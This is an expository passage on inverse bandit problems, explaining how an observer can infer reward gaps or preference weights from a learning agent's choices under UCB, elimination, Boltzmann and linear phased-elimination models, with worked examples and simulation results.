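Chen and Lu conjecture a formula for the size of the bias at any gap. For two identical machines and a standard UCB learner, it gives a downward bias of 1/√(2 log T) times the usual random error of the average. This ratio is about 21% after T = 100,000 rounds and falls very slowly, to about 16% after a billion, so the bias in this case is small compared with the random error. They derived the formula heuristically, and it agreed well with simulations.

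A more serious difficulty is that the switching round is random. The learner gives up on B when B's average looks bad, so the observer sees that average at an atypical moment. Guo and colleagues handle this by proving that the average is accurate at every count the learner could plausibly have reached. In the first casino with T = 100,000, this means all counts up to about 4,100. Covering every count at once makes the guarantee looser. After 1,000 plays, B's average is typically off by 0.015, but the guarantee allows an error of 0.09. The logarithm in the theorem also comes from covering every count.

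For UCB learners, the logarithm may be avoidable. Khamaru and Zhang showed that in long UCB records, each machine's average behaves like the average of an ordinary sample, with an error of order 1/√n. This happens because the play counts settle near fixed values, so a random stopping point distorts the average less than it otherwise could. They compared UCB with a learner that plays the machine with the best average 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. In 5,000 simulated runs with two identical machines, the second machine's average followed the usual bell curve under UCB but not under the other rule.

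UCB raises a further problem because the learner might have played A only a few times by the switching round, which would make A's average unreliable. Elimination avoids this because the learner has played A and B equally often when it drops B. To rule this out for UCB, Guo and colleagues first show that the learner must have played B a minimum number of times. Otherwise, B's interval would be so wide that B would always have a higher score than A, yet the learner must return to A at some point in the third quarter of the record because it can't fill that many rounds with inferior machines. A similar argument then gives a minimum for A.

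These minimums depend on T and the gap in the right way, but their constants are very loose. In the first casino with T = 100,000, the proof guarantees that a UCB learner plays B between 16 and about 4,100 times, and the typical number is 232. The theorem establishes how fast the error shrinks, but for an error bar on a particular record, an observer would do better to use the usual random error of an average of n payoffs.

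### When the observer doesn't know the width

All of this assumes the observer has the learner's exact formula. Petriconi and colleagues call this a "white-box" setting and present it as the main difference between their work and that of Guo and colleagues. The requirement is reasonable for a laboratory that runs a published algorithm with known settings, but much less so for a friend in a casino. It also rules out learners that randomize, such as Thompson sampling, because they sometimes play a machine that doesn't have the highest score, and then neither inequality holds.

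An observer who knows that the learner uses elimination or UCB, but not the constant that sets the width of its intervals, can recover only the ratios of the gaps, as with a wrong σ. No estimator can recover their scale without further knowledge. If the casino doubled every payoff and the learner doubled every interval, all the scores would double, each comparison would come out as before, and the learner would make the same choices. An observer who knew neither the size of the payoffs nor the width of the intervals couldn't tell the two situations apart. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* gives a formula for a UCB learner's typical play counts in a record of any length, and each gap appears in it only divided by the width constant. One outside fact is enough to restore the scale. If the observer learns that B's gap is 0.3, for example, they can work out the constant from B's count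 and apply it to every other machine.

Published versions of these algorithms use different widths, so this problem is likely to come up in practice. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* replaces log T with log(T²/δ), where δ is a small probability of failure that the designer chooses. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an elimination learner the width √(log(4Kn²/δ) / (2n)). The table shows what the record with 1,200 plays of B and 300 of C would imply under each width, for an elimination learner with T = 100,000, K = 3 and δ = 0.01.

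| Width | Gap of B | Gap of C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(2 log T / n) | 0.28 | 0.55 | 2.00 |
| The same with α = 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| The same with α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| √(2 log(T²/δ) / n) | 0.43 | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| √(log(4Kn²/δ) / (2n)) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.87 |

The estimates for B range from 0.19 to 0.67. If the observer knows that a play never pays more than one coin, they can rule out α = 0.25, since no machine can trail by 1.34 coins. The other rows all remain possible.

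The last row shows that the ratios can also be wrong when the formula for the width is unknown, although an unknown constant factor doesn't affect them. The width in that row contains n inside the logarithm, so it isn't a fixed multiple of the standard width, and the ratio is 1.87 instead of 2. The difference is small because logarithms change slowly. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* mentions another common variant, which uses the current round t in place of T so that the learner doesn't need to know the horizon. That variant would also shift the ratios slightly.

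A mistake about the horizon is less harmful than a mistake about the formula. If the learner had planned for a million rounds and the observer assumed 100,000, the true widths would be only 10% larger than the observer thought. The observer would underestimate every gap by about 9% but still get their ratios right.

### Tests on simulated records

Guo and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated records, and the observer always knew the learner's formula. In the basic experiment, two options had mean payoffs of 1 and 0.5, and the payoffs had a standard deviation of 1. They ran learners with α set to 0.15 and 0.25 over horizons of 500 to 5,000 rounds. For UCB, they averaged the squared error of the estimates over 100 runs.

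The error fell as the records got longer, and fell faster for the learners with the larger α. Plotting squared error against regret instead of time made the curves for the two values of α coincide. On logarithmic scales, the slope was very close to −1, so doubling the learner's regret roughly halved the observer's squared error. The two-machine version of the theorem predicts this relation. Elimination learners gave similar results.

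The agreement is better than the theorem guarantees, so the estimators evidently work under looser conditions than the proof needs. At α = 0.25, the theorem requires about 9,000 rounds for a gap of 0.5, and none of those records was that long. At α = 0.15, only records of more than roughly 4,300 rounds were long enough. The proof also assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, but these payoffs followed a bell curve with no upper or lower limit.

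The theory also accounts for the larger errors at larger gaps in the test with four options. The worst option in that test trails the best by three times as much as the second-best does, so an elimination learner plays it about a ninth as often, and the error should be about three times as large.

In a further test, the gap shrank as the horizon T grew, in proportion to either 1/T^0.05 or 1/√T. At 5,000 rounds, these formulas give gaps of 0.65 and 0.014. The error fell as T grew in both cases, and faster for the gap that shrank faster. The faster fall is not very impressive, because at 5,000 rounds an observer who always answered "zero" would be off by only 0.014 in the 1/√T case.

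#### Battery charging

The main application uses data on fast charging from a 2020 study by Attia and colleagues. A charging protocol specifies which currents to apply as a battery fills up, and it affects how many charging cycles the battery survives. The data cover 224 protocols in several temperature regimes. A laboratory looking for the best protocol faces a bandit problem in which each protocol is an option and the battery's lifetime is the payoff. An observer who has the laboratory's list of tests but not the results could try to infer how long batteries last under each protocol on the list.

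Guo and colleagues had no real record of this kind, so they simulated one. They fitted a bell curve to each protocol's lifetimes, using laboratory data and physical simulation, and let a UCB learner with α = 0.25 choose among the protocols. In the high-temperature regime, average lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles. The team divided that range into 20 bands and picked one protocol from each. Over 250 runs, the estimates for three randomly chosen protocols improved steadily as the record grew.

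They also compared temperature regimes, using four protocols in each. One protocol lasted about equally long in both, but the observer estimated its lifetime more accurately in the low-temperature regime. Lifetimes there ranged only from 901 to 962 cycles, so the protocol's lifetime was closer to the best and the learner tested it more often. Part of the advantage comes from the narrow range itself, because an observer who knows the best lifetime and guesses it for every protocol can't be wrong by more than 61 cycles.

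The learner in these tests also made inference unusually easy. Its intervals were 5σ√((T^α − 1)/(αn)) wide, where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The multiplier is usually √2, and using 5 instead makes the learner test an inferior protocol about 12 times as often. Guo and colleagues also ran a learner with α = 0.001, which is almost the standard rule, on a large set of protocols. The error again fell for all of them as the record grew from 25,000 to 45,000 and then 70,000 rounds. In a real laboratory, each round would require charging and draining a battery until it wore out.

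#### Gene expression

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues applied the UCB estimator to a search for genes that help influenza replicate. In the original experiments, published in 2008, Hao and colleagues suppressed about 13,000 genes in fruit fly cells, one at a time. They infected the cells with a fluorescent virus and measured how brightly the cells glowed. A dim glow suggests the virus needs the suppressed gene. Guo and colleagues treated each gene as an option, with the brightness as its reward, and rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1.

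They drew sets of 100, 200 and 400 genes, always including one particular gene, and tracked the error for that gene. The error fell as the record grew and hardly depended on how many other genes were in the set. The theorem predicts this, because the number of options, K, appears in its error bound only as √K inside a logarithm. For a gene that the learner tests 1,000 times, going from 100 options to 400 raises the bound by less than 4%.

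The number of options has a much larger effect on the required length of the record, because the learner has to test each gene many times before discarding it. With 400 genes and no gap larger than 1, the theorem applies only to records of at least 320,000 rounds, even with the standard width.

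## A learner mistaken for an expert

Suppose an observer has the record with 98,500 plays of A, 1,200 of B and 300 of C, but doesn't realise that the friend was learning. If the observer takes the friend for a perfect expert, who would only play the best machines, they must conclude that A, B and C are all worth the same. A more forgiving observer would assume that the friend is noisily rational and that the plays of B and C are mistakes.

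Under the Boltzmann model, the inferred gaps are ln(98,500/1,200) = 4.41 for B and ln(98,500/300) = 5.79 for C, in units of 1/β. The ratio of C's gap to B's is therefore 1.31 for any β, but it is 2 when the counts are read correctly, as the record of an elimination learner.

The two readings differ because a noisily rational agent avoids bad machines far more sharply than an elimination learner does. An elimination learner plays a machine with twice the gap about a quarter as often. If C's gap were twice B's, a noisily rational agent who played B 1,200 times would have played C only about 15 times. The observer sees 300 plays of C and concludes that C can't be much worse than B.

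This mistake would cost the friend money. Suppose machine A can be played only through a lever that plays A with probability 0.3 and C otherwise, and the observer must choose between the lever and B on the friend's behalf. With a ratio of 1.31, the observer prefers the lever whenever the probability of A is above 0.24, and so picks it. In the first casino, where A, B and C are worth 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the lever pays 0.28 coins per play on average, while B pays 0.4.

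The inferred gaps also depend on how long the observer watches. The last row of this table applies if the friend keeps playing A.

| Rounds watched | Plays of A | Inferred gap of B, times β | Inferred gap of C, times β | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 1,200 | 0 | 1.39 | – |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | 1.96 | 3.34 | 1.71 |
| 100,000 | 98,500 | 4.41 | 5.79 | 1.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 998,500 | 6.72 | 8.11 | 1.21 |

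The machines' payouts never change, but each tenfold increase in the length of the record eventually adds about 2.3 to both inferred gaps. The difference between the gaps stays at ln 4, or 1.39, so their ratio drifts towards 1 and C comes to look hardly worse than B. A UCB learner causes the same drift, because its plays of B grow only with the logarithm of T while its plays of A grow almost as fast as T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that the Boltzmann model could describe exploration if β rose over time, but an observer who keeps β constant attributes that rise to the rewards.

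The order of the choices would reveal the mistake, but an observer who keeps only the totals loses this evidence. A noisily rational agent who plays C 0.3% of the time should play it about 8 times in the first 2,700 rounds and about 290 times in the rest. The friend played it 300 times in the first 2,700 rounds and never again.

### What survives a wrong model

Despite the misreading, the observer still ranks the machines correctly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an observer with a wrong model can still draw correct conclusions like this one. They define a behavioural model as a function that turns rewards into behaviour. The agent follows one model, but the observer assumes another and infers rewards that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The inferred rewards might have the same best policies as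 the true ones or, by a stricter standard, might rank every possible policy in the same order.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the best policies right if the agent tries every action and, in each situation, takes the best one most often. That is a mild condition, and the friend's totals meet it. The observer gets the full ranking of policies right only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer's only mistake is the value of β. In the casino, a policy can be any mixture of machines, so ranking them all requires the correct ratios between the gaps in the machines' rewards. With only two machines there is just one gap, so there is no ratio to get wrong. The perfect-expert model isn't robust to any error in its assumptions about how the agent behaves.

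These results assume a fixed policy and unlimited data. A learner changes its policy, and early in the record the machine it has played most may not be the best one. After 2,700 rounds, the friend had played A and B equally often.

Skalse and Abate measured the size of the error in a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they are as opposed as possible. They proved that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can produce a distance close to 1 between the inferred and true rewards.

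Two nearly equal machines show how this can happen. If they are worth 0.500 and 0.501 coins and β is 5, the agent plays them on 49.9% and 50.1% of rounds. Swapping their values swaps these shares, so a shift of about a quarter of a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The distance ignores the scale of the rewards, so it treats this reversal as the largest possible error, although choosing the wrong machine loses only a thousandth of a coin per play. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but an error that is large by this measure may lead to little lost reward.

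Their result about discount factors is more troubling for tasks with many states. In 2022 they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct rewards. In 2024 they proved that this isn't guaranteed, however close the assumed factor is to the true one. The guarantee fails because some changes to the rewards cancel out for an agent with one discount factor but not for an agent with another.

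Such a change assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. For an agent whose discount factor is γ, these additions cancel along any path except for a constant set by the starting state, so they don't affect its choices. If the observer uses γ = 0.99 but the agent's factor is 0.98, a remainder of 0.01 × Φ stays at every state the agent enters. A state with Φ = 1,000 then appears to carry 10 extra points per visit, and the error can be arbitrarily large because Φ has no upper limit. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward.

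*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Hong and colleagues also constructed cases in which a tiny modelling error ruins the inference, but they regard these as contrived, because the agent's behaviour has to be odd at exactly the actions in the data. They proved that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times the model's error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's real choices and the assumed ones. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action attractive again.

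Skalse and Abate object that this proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often the condition holds. For a learner, the modelling error also persists however long the record becomes. Once the friend has settled on A, they always play it, while a noisily rational agent with the correct gaps and β = 5 would play it 78.6% of the time. The divergence is ln(1/0.786), or 0.24 per choice.

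More recently, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that when an expert is slightly mistaken about its goal, an agent acting on the inferred reward still does about as well as the expert in new environments, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This guarantee requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. A learner breaks this condition because it starts exploring again in each new casino.

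### Testing the expert assumption on learners

Chan and colleagues tested directly what happens when an observer takes a learner for an expert. In their inverse bandit problem, the observer infers the payout rates from a person's choices and an assumed strategy. They simulated four machines, each paying one coin or nothing, and drew every payout rate at random between 0 and 1. The simulated people followed one of five strategies:

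- ε-greedy, which plays the machine with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, with the next machine picked at random after a failure.
- Thompson sampling.
- The upper credible limit rule, a randomized relative of UCB that psychologists have used to model people.
- The Gittins index rule, the best possible strategy for an endless game in which later coins count for less.

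After five choices, the observer calculated how plausible each combination of payout rates was. Chan and colleagues report the logarithm of the probability density at the true rates. Converting their figures from logarithms gives how many times more weight the observer put on the true rates after watching the choices than before.

| Strategy | Observer knows the strategy | Observer assumes a noisy expert |
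|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 1.63 | 0.79 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Gittins index | 2.56 | 1.22 |

A figure below 1 means that the observer would have done better to ignore the choices. When the observer assumed the learner was an expert, the figure was below 1 for three of the five learners. Knowing the learner's strategy always helped, but for Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit rule it did little more than keep the observer from becoming overconfident, because these learners randomize so heavily that five choices contain almost no information.

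The noisy expert in these tests played the best machine 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. When the person really was such an expert and the observer knew it, the figure was 4.7, higher than for any learner. An expert goes to the best machine at once, whereas a learner has barely started learning after five rounds, and the extra information a learner gives about the gaps takes longer to appear.

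### Helping someone who is still learning

In the main experiments, the observer is a robot that chooses which machine to play. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for a machine, the robot plays one, and the person sees the payoff. The robot sees only the requests. Chan and colleagues call this setup the assistive multi-armed bandit.

If the person is a noisy expert, the robot can play whichever machine the person has requested most often. On average, it will make only a finite number of mistakes, even in an endless game. The same policy can fail with a learner. Suppose the person knows that one machine pays 0.5 on average and tries an unfamiliar one that averages 0.7. If the first play pays nothing, a greedy learner goes back to requesting the familiar machine. The robot takes the repeated requests as evidence that the familiar machine is better and never plays the other one again. A robot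 that expects this can occasionally play every machine, whatever the person requests, so that the person gains enough experience to request the right one.

People who do better alone are not necessarily easier to help. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy for a person playing alone, but a robot that knows a person is following it can work out every payoff, because the person asks for the same machine after a coin and a different one after a failure. The robot can then play as well as if it had seen the coins. In the simulations, this pair had a regret of 3.5 coins over 50 rounds, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy playing alone. When the robot instead assumed the person was an expert, the regret doubled.

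Across several variants of the strategies, the pair's regret was lower when the person's first five requests contained more information about which machine was best, with a correlation of −0.82. People with less random strategies were generally easier to help. Win-stay, lose-shift had an advantage partly because the robot intercepted the requests, so a bad request carried no penalty. It was less attractive in versions of the game where the person's own choices took effect.

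### Whether a wrong model of learning is safer

An observer who assumes that someone is learning must also assume how they learn, and can be wrong about that too. Chan and colleagues tested this by training a robot for each learning strategy and pairing each robot with every kind of person. Averaging their results over the five learners gives the following changes in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no help.

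| What the robot assumes | Average change, in coins | Pairings in which help was better than none |
|---|---|---|
| The correct learning strategy | +1.64 | 4 of 5 |
| A wrong learning strategy | −0.24 | 9 of 20 |
| A noisy expert | −1.27 | 1 of 5 |

A wrong model of learning did better than the expert model in 16 of the 20 pairings, but on average it was still slightly worse than no help. Results depended heavily on which wrong model the robot used. A robot trained for ε-greedy learners helped every learner except the one following the Gittins rule, which already played so well that no robot improved on it. A robot trained for the Gittins rule harmed four of the five learners.

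Mistaking an expert for a learner was usually less harmful. When the person was a noisy expert, four of the five robots trained for learners still helped, and only the Gittins robot did harm, costing 3.09 coins. When a person's level of expertise is unknown, these results favour assuming that they are learning. However, the results come from short games with simulated people, and they measure how well the robots helped rather than how accurately they inferred the rewards.

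A wrong learning rule can give worse estimates of the gaps than the expert assumption does. Suppose an observer applies the UCB formula to the friend's elimination record. The estimated gap of B is then the difference between the widths of B's and A's intervals at the last play of B. The friend had played both machines 1,200 times by then, so the widths are equal and the estimated gap is zero. The estimated gap of C is also zero, because A and C had each been played 300 times at the last play of C. The noisily rational reading at least puts the machines in the right order, while the UCB estimates make all three look equally good.

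Estimates also drift when an observer mistakes an expert for a learner, but in the other direction. In the first casino, the true gaps are 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. For the noisily rational expert with β = 5, the UCB formula gives gaps of about 0.15 and 0.46 after 1,000 rounds, and about 0.02 and 0.06 after 100,000. The estimates shrink because the expert never stops making mistakes, and the observer takes each new one as a sign that the machines are nearly equal.

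An observer can check for both mistakes by estimating the gaps from part of the record and again from the whole. The estimates should settle down if the model is right, but they keep growing or shrinking under these wrong models. The record must be long enough for this drift to show, and passing the check doesn't prove that the model is right.

Human learners may fit none of the available formulas exactly. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people randomize their choices, but leave learners that randomize as an open problem. Other human habits can mislead an observer just as badly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning range. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equal. In simulations where the observer knew which kind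 of irrationality was present, the quality of the inference varied from one kind to another, but wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality had a far larger effect and made the inference worse.

### Inferring the rule as well as the rewards

Given these risks, an observer might try to infer both the agent's decision rule and its rewards from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They model an agent as a reward function paired with a decision rule, which they call a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

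The friend's record therefore has many explanations besides a learner who wants coins. The friend might care about nothing and be following a script. They might value exactly these choices in themselves. Or they might want to lose coins but use a decision rule that reverses every preference, so the two reversals cancel and all the choices stay the same.

This ambiguity is worse than the one about perfect experts, because offering the agent new choices may not remove it. Amin and Singh could learn more by redesigning an expert's environment because they knew that the expert would always choose what was best for it. Without that knowledge, each new choice has as many explanations as the old ones. Watching the agent learn does not solve the problem either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also covers behaviour that depends on the agent's entire past, which can be treated as part of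 its current situation.

Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. A short program can turn any explanation into one of the trivial ones by running the planner on the rewards, recording the resulting behaviour, and attributing that behaviour to an indifferent agent. The trivial explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. The reversed explanation is also about as simple as the original, because reversing it only adds two minus signs.

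The remaining step is to show that the explanation people would consider reasonable is substantially more complex than the trivial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the strength of every bias, that judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of effort have not produced a simple theory. These arguments make it plausible that the reasonable explanation is complex, but it could still be among the shortest programs that produce the behaviour. The reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposite by simplicity alone.

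The observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner that doesn't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest that people share them, since people often agree about what others want. One example is the assumption that the friend is a no-regret learner. It rules out the possibility that the friend is trying to lose coins and failing, because the friend's regret, measured by their own preferences, would then grow in every round. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this assumption alone identifies only the best option.

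Another solution, proposed in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to collect behaviour on tasks with known rewards and train a program to map behaviour directly to rewards. In the casino, the observer could first watch the friend play machines whose payout rates are public. This would show how quickly the friend gives up on a machine with a known gap, and the observer could then apply that relationship to the machines whose rates are unknown. The method replaces an assumption about the friend's rule with the assumption that the friend behaves similarly on both sets of machines.

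### When the observer knows the evidence

Uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer even when the agent isn't learning. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) studied an agent that makes many yes-or-no decisions, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor estimates the probability q of a heart attack from each patient's symptoms and test results. The observer knows q for each patient and wants to infer how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes.

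Let q be the probability that a patient is having a heart attack, c the loss from treating a healthy patient, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a heart attack. The expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. If the doctor treats a patient with a 12% probability of a heart attack but sends home one with 9%, c lies between 0.09 and 0.12.

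Patients whose diagnosis is certain reveal nothing about c. Every sensible doctor treats when q is 1 and doesn't when q is 0, so the observer can't distinguish a cautious doctor from a reckless one. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can reliably estimate c from such decisions, however many there are. With uncertain cases, the number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is at most

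log(2/δ) / (p × ε),

where p measures how common patients near the doctor's threshold are. If every value of q is equally common, so that p is 1, then 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Halving the error takes only twice as many decisions, compared with four times as many plays for a slot machine's gap. The observer has an easier task here because they know q exactly and no luck blurs the doctor's threshold.

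In this method, the observer knows how strong the evidence was and works out how much the doctor required. With elimination learners, the observer instead knows how much evidence the learner requires before dropping a machine, and works out from the timing how bad the machine looked. An observer who knows neither the strength of the evidence nor the amount required faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

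An observer can misjudge a doctor's priorities if they don't know that the doctor ignored some of the evidence. Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure and heart rate, but their probabilities of a heart attack, given their ECGs, are 5% and 35%. A doctor who doesn't look at the ECGs estimates a 20% risk for both and, with c = 0.1, treats both. An observer who assumes that the doctor read the ECGs concludes from the first patient's treatment that c is at most 0.05, and so that the doctor considers a missed heart attack at least 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. The true figure is 9.

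Laidlaw and Russell showed that if the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses, the same formula applies, with the probabilities recalculated from that evidence alone. If the observer knows only a list of possibilities, they can still recover c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, several values of c remain possible even with unlimited data. In all these cases the doctor applies one fixed rule, so the method doesn't cover a doctor whose judgement is still improving.

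## A learner whose options share features

In the casino, playing machine B reveals nothing about machine C. A film service choosing films for a viewer is better off, because someone who enjoys one thriller will probably enjoy another. Suppose the service describes each film by two numbers, one for suspense and one for humour, and the viewer's average enjoyment is a weighted sum of the two:

reward = θ₁ × suspense + θ₂ × humour.

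The weights θ₁ and θ₂ describe the viewer's taste, and the film service doesn't know them. The service is the learner. Each evening it shows one film from a fixed catalogue and sees the viewer's rating. This is an example of a linear bandit, in which each option is a list of d features, θ is a list of d unknown weights, and the reward for choosing an option is the weighted sum of its features plus random noise. The observer sees only which films the service showed, and tries to work out θ.

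Without noise, the service could learn θ in two evenings. A film with suspense 1 and humour 0 would reveal θ₁, and a film with the scores reversed would reveal θ₂. Ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, would give θ = (0.8, 0.6), and the service could then predict the rating of every other film. Noise slows the learning, but each rating still improves the predictions for films the service has never shown. The observer benefits in the same way, because an estimate of θ gives a value for every film, including new ones.

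Guha and colleagues proved that an observer can estimate θ from a single record if the learner uses a rule called phased elimination and the options meet certain geometric conditions.

### Phased elimination

Phased elimination adapts the simple elimination rule to options that share features. The learner works in phases, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and aims for an accuracy of ε = 2^(−phase), which is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. In each phase, it does the following:

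1. It draws up a sampling plan, which gives each remaining option a share of the plays. The plan makes the largest uncertainty about any remaining option's reward as small as possible.
2. It follows the plan until its reward estimates for all the remaining options are very probably within ι × ε of the truth, where ι is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. It estimates θ by least squares, which means finding the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual payoffs. It uses only the payoffs from the current phase.
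4. It removes every option whose estimated reward trails the highest estimate by more than 2ε.

If N is the number of options at the start and δ is a small probability of failure, phase ℓ takes about

(2d / (ιε)²) × log(N × ℓ(ℓ + 1) / δ)

rounds. With two features, 4,000 films, ι = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, the first four phases last about 870, 3,800, 15,800 and 65,100 rounds. Each phase is a little over four times as long as the one before, because halving the error takes four times as many plays.

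The switching-round method no longer works, because it estimates a machine's gap from the number of times the learner played that machine. With d features, a good sampling plan never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different options, which is 3 of the 4,000 films when there are two features. The service therefore drops most bad films without ever showing them, based on what it learned from other films. The plan sets how many times each of the remaining films is shown in a phase, regardless of their ratings in that phase.

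The phase in which the learner removes an option depends on the payoffs, but it gives only a rough estimate of the gap. A simple elimination learner checks its averages after every sweep, so the observer could work out the difference between two averages to within 0.002 coins. A phased elimination learner checks only at the end of each phase, and its threshold halves from one check to the next.

Suppose the learner's estimates are as accurate as it intends. The learner removes an option at the end of a phase when the option's estimate trails by more than 2ε. Each of the two estimates being compared could be off by up to ιε, so the option's true gap is more than 2(1 − ι)ε. The option also survived the previous phase, when the threshold and the possible errors were twice as large, so its true gap is at most 4(1 + ι)ε. With ι = 1/2, the gap is between ε and 6ε. This range is wide, but it narrows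 in absolute terms as ε shrinks.

### From removed options to weights

Guha and colleagues' estimator uses only the options that the learner removed at the end of the last phase. These have rewards close to the best option's reward, μ*, which the observer is assumed to know. The observer picks d of them that point in well-separated directions and assigns each one the same reward,

μ* − 2(1 + ι)ε.

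This estimate is halfway between μ* and the lowest reward such an option could have, so it is off by at most 2(1 + ι)ε. The observer then uses least squares to find the weights that produce these estimated rewards. With d options and d unknown weights, this amounts to solving d equations exactly.

For example, suppose the squares of each film's suspense and humour scores add up to 1, so that the films lie on a circle. If the viewer's true weights are 0.8 for suspense and 0.6 for humour, the best film has those same scores and a reward of 1. After phase 6, with ι = 1/2, the observer assigns a reward of 1 − 3/64, or 0.953, to the films that the service has just removed.

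Suppose the observer picks one film with more suspense than the best film, scoring (0.96, 0.28), and one with more humour, scoring (0.6, 0.8). Their true rewards are 0.936 and 0.96. The observer solves

0.96 θ₁ + 0.28 θ₂ = 0.953
0.6 θ₁ + 0.8 θ₂ = 0.953

and gets weights of about 0.83 and 0.57, an error of 4% of the length of θ.

If the observer had replaced the humorous film with a second suspenseful one, scoring (0.923, 0.385), the estimated weights would have been 0.90 and 0.32, an error of 30%. The assigned rewards are within 0.02 of the truth in both cases, so the larger error comes from the choice of films. Each equation describes a line of possible weights, and the estimate is the point where the two lines cross. Films with similar scores give nearly parallel lines, so a small error in either reward moves the crossing point far.

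The size of this effect depends on the angle between the films. If the two films lie at an angle φ on either side of the best one, and one reward is e too high and the other e too low, the estimate of θ shifts sideways by e / sin φ. With e = 0.01, the shift is 0.02 when φ is 30 degrees and 0.57 when φ is 1 degree.

With more features, the proof assumes that the d options are spaced evenly around the best one, like the corners of a triangle for three features or a tetrahedron for four. The published selection rule doesn't quite ensure this, because it checks the size of each option's angle from the best one but not which side it is on. With two features, an observer following the rule could choose two films from the same side, so the observer has to prevent this separately.

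### How the shape of the options affects the error

A longer record makes the assigned rewards more accurate, but the last options to go are then also closer to the best option, and so to each other. The constant w describes how quickly they close in. Guha and colleagues assume that in each of the d directions the learner's last removals include an option whose angle from the best one is at least

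(3(1 − ι)ε)^(1/w).

A larger w means that options can be far apart even when their rewards are almost equal. Geometrically, w measures how flat the edge of the set of options is around the best one.

The error in the weights is roughly the error in the rewards divided by the angle. This is ε / ε^(1/w), or ε^(1 − 1/w). The length of the record, T, grows in proportion to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so ε shrinks like T^(−1/2). The error in θ, relative to its length, is therefore of order

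T^(−(w − 1)/(2w)).

| w | Edge near the best option | Error shrinks like | Growth in the record needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sharp corner | No guarantee | – |
| 1.5 | Blunter corner | T^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 2 | Circle or sphere | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 5 | Flatter than a circle | T^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| Towards infinity | Flat | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |

If the best option is at a sharp corner of the set of options, the gap between another option's reward and the best reward is proportional to the angle between the two options. The errors in the rewards and the angles then shrink at the same rate, so a longer record may not improve the estimate. If the options lie on a circle, an option at a small angle φ from the best one has a reward gap of about φ²/2, so an option with a gap of ε is at an angle of about √(2ε). The angle then shrinks more slowly than the reward error,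 so a longer record does improve the estimate.

Guha and colleagues show that suitable sets of options exist for every w of at least 1, but they build each set for a particular final value of ε. With a fixed, finite catalogue, the learner eventually removes every film except the best, and the observer's error then stops falling. The estimator is therefore consistent only if the catalogue contains enough films close to the best one, given the length of the record.

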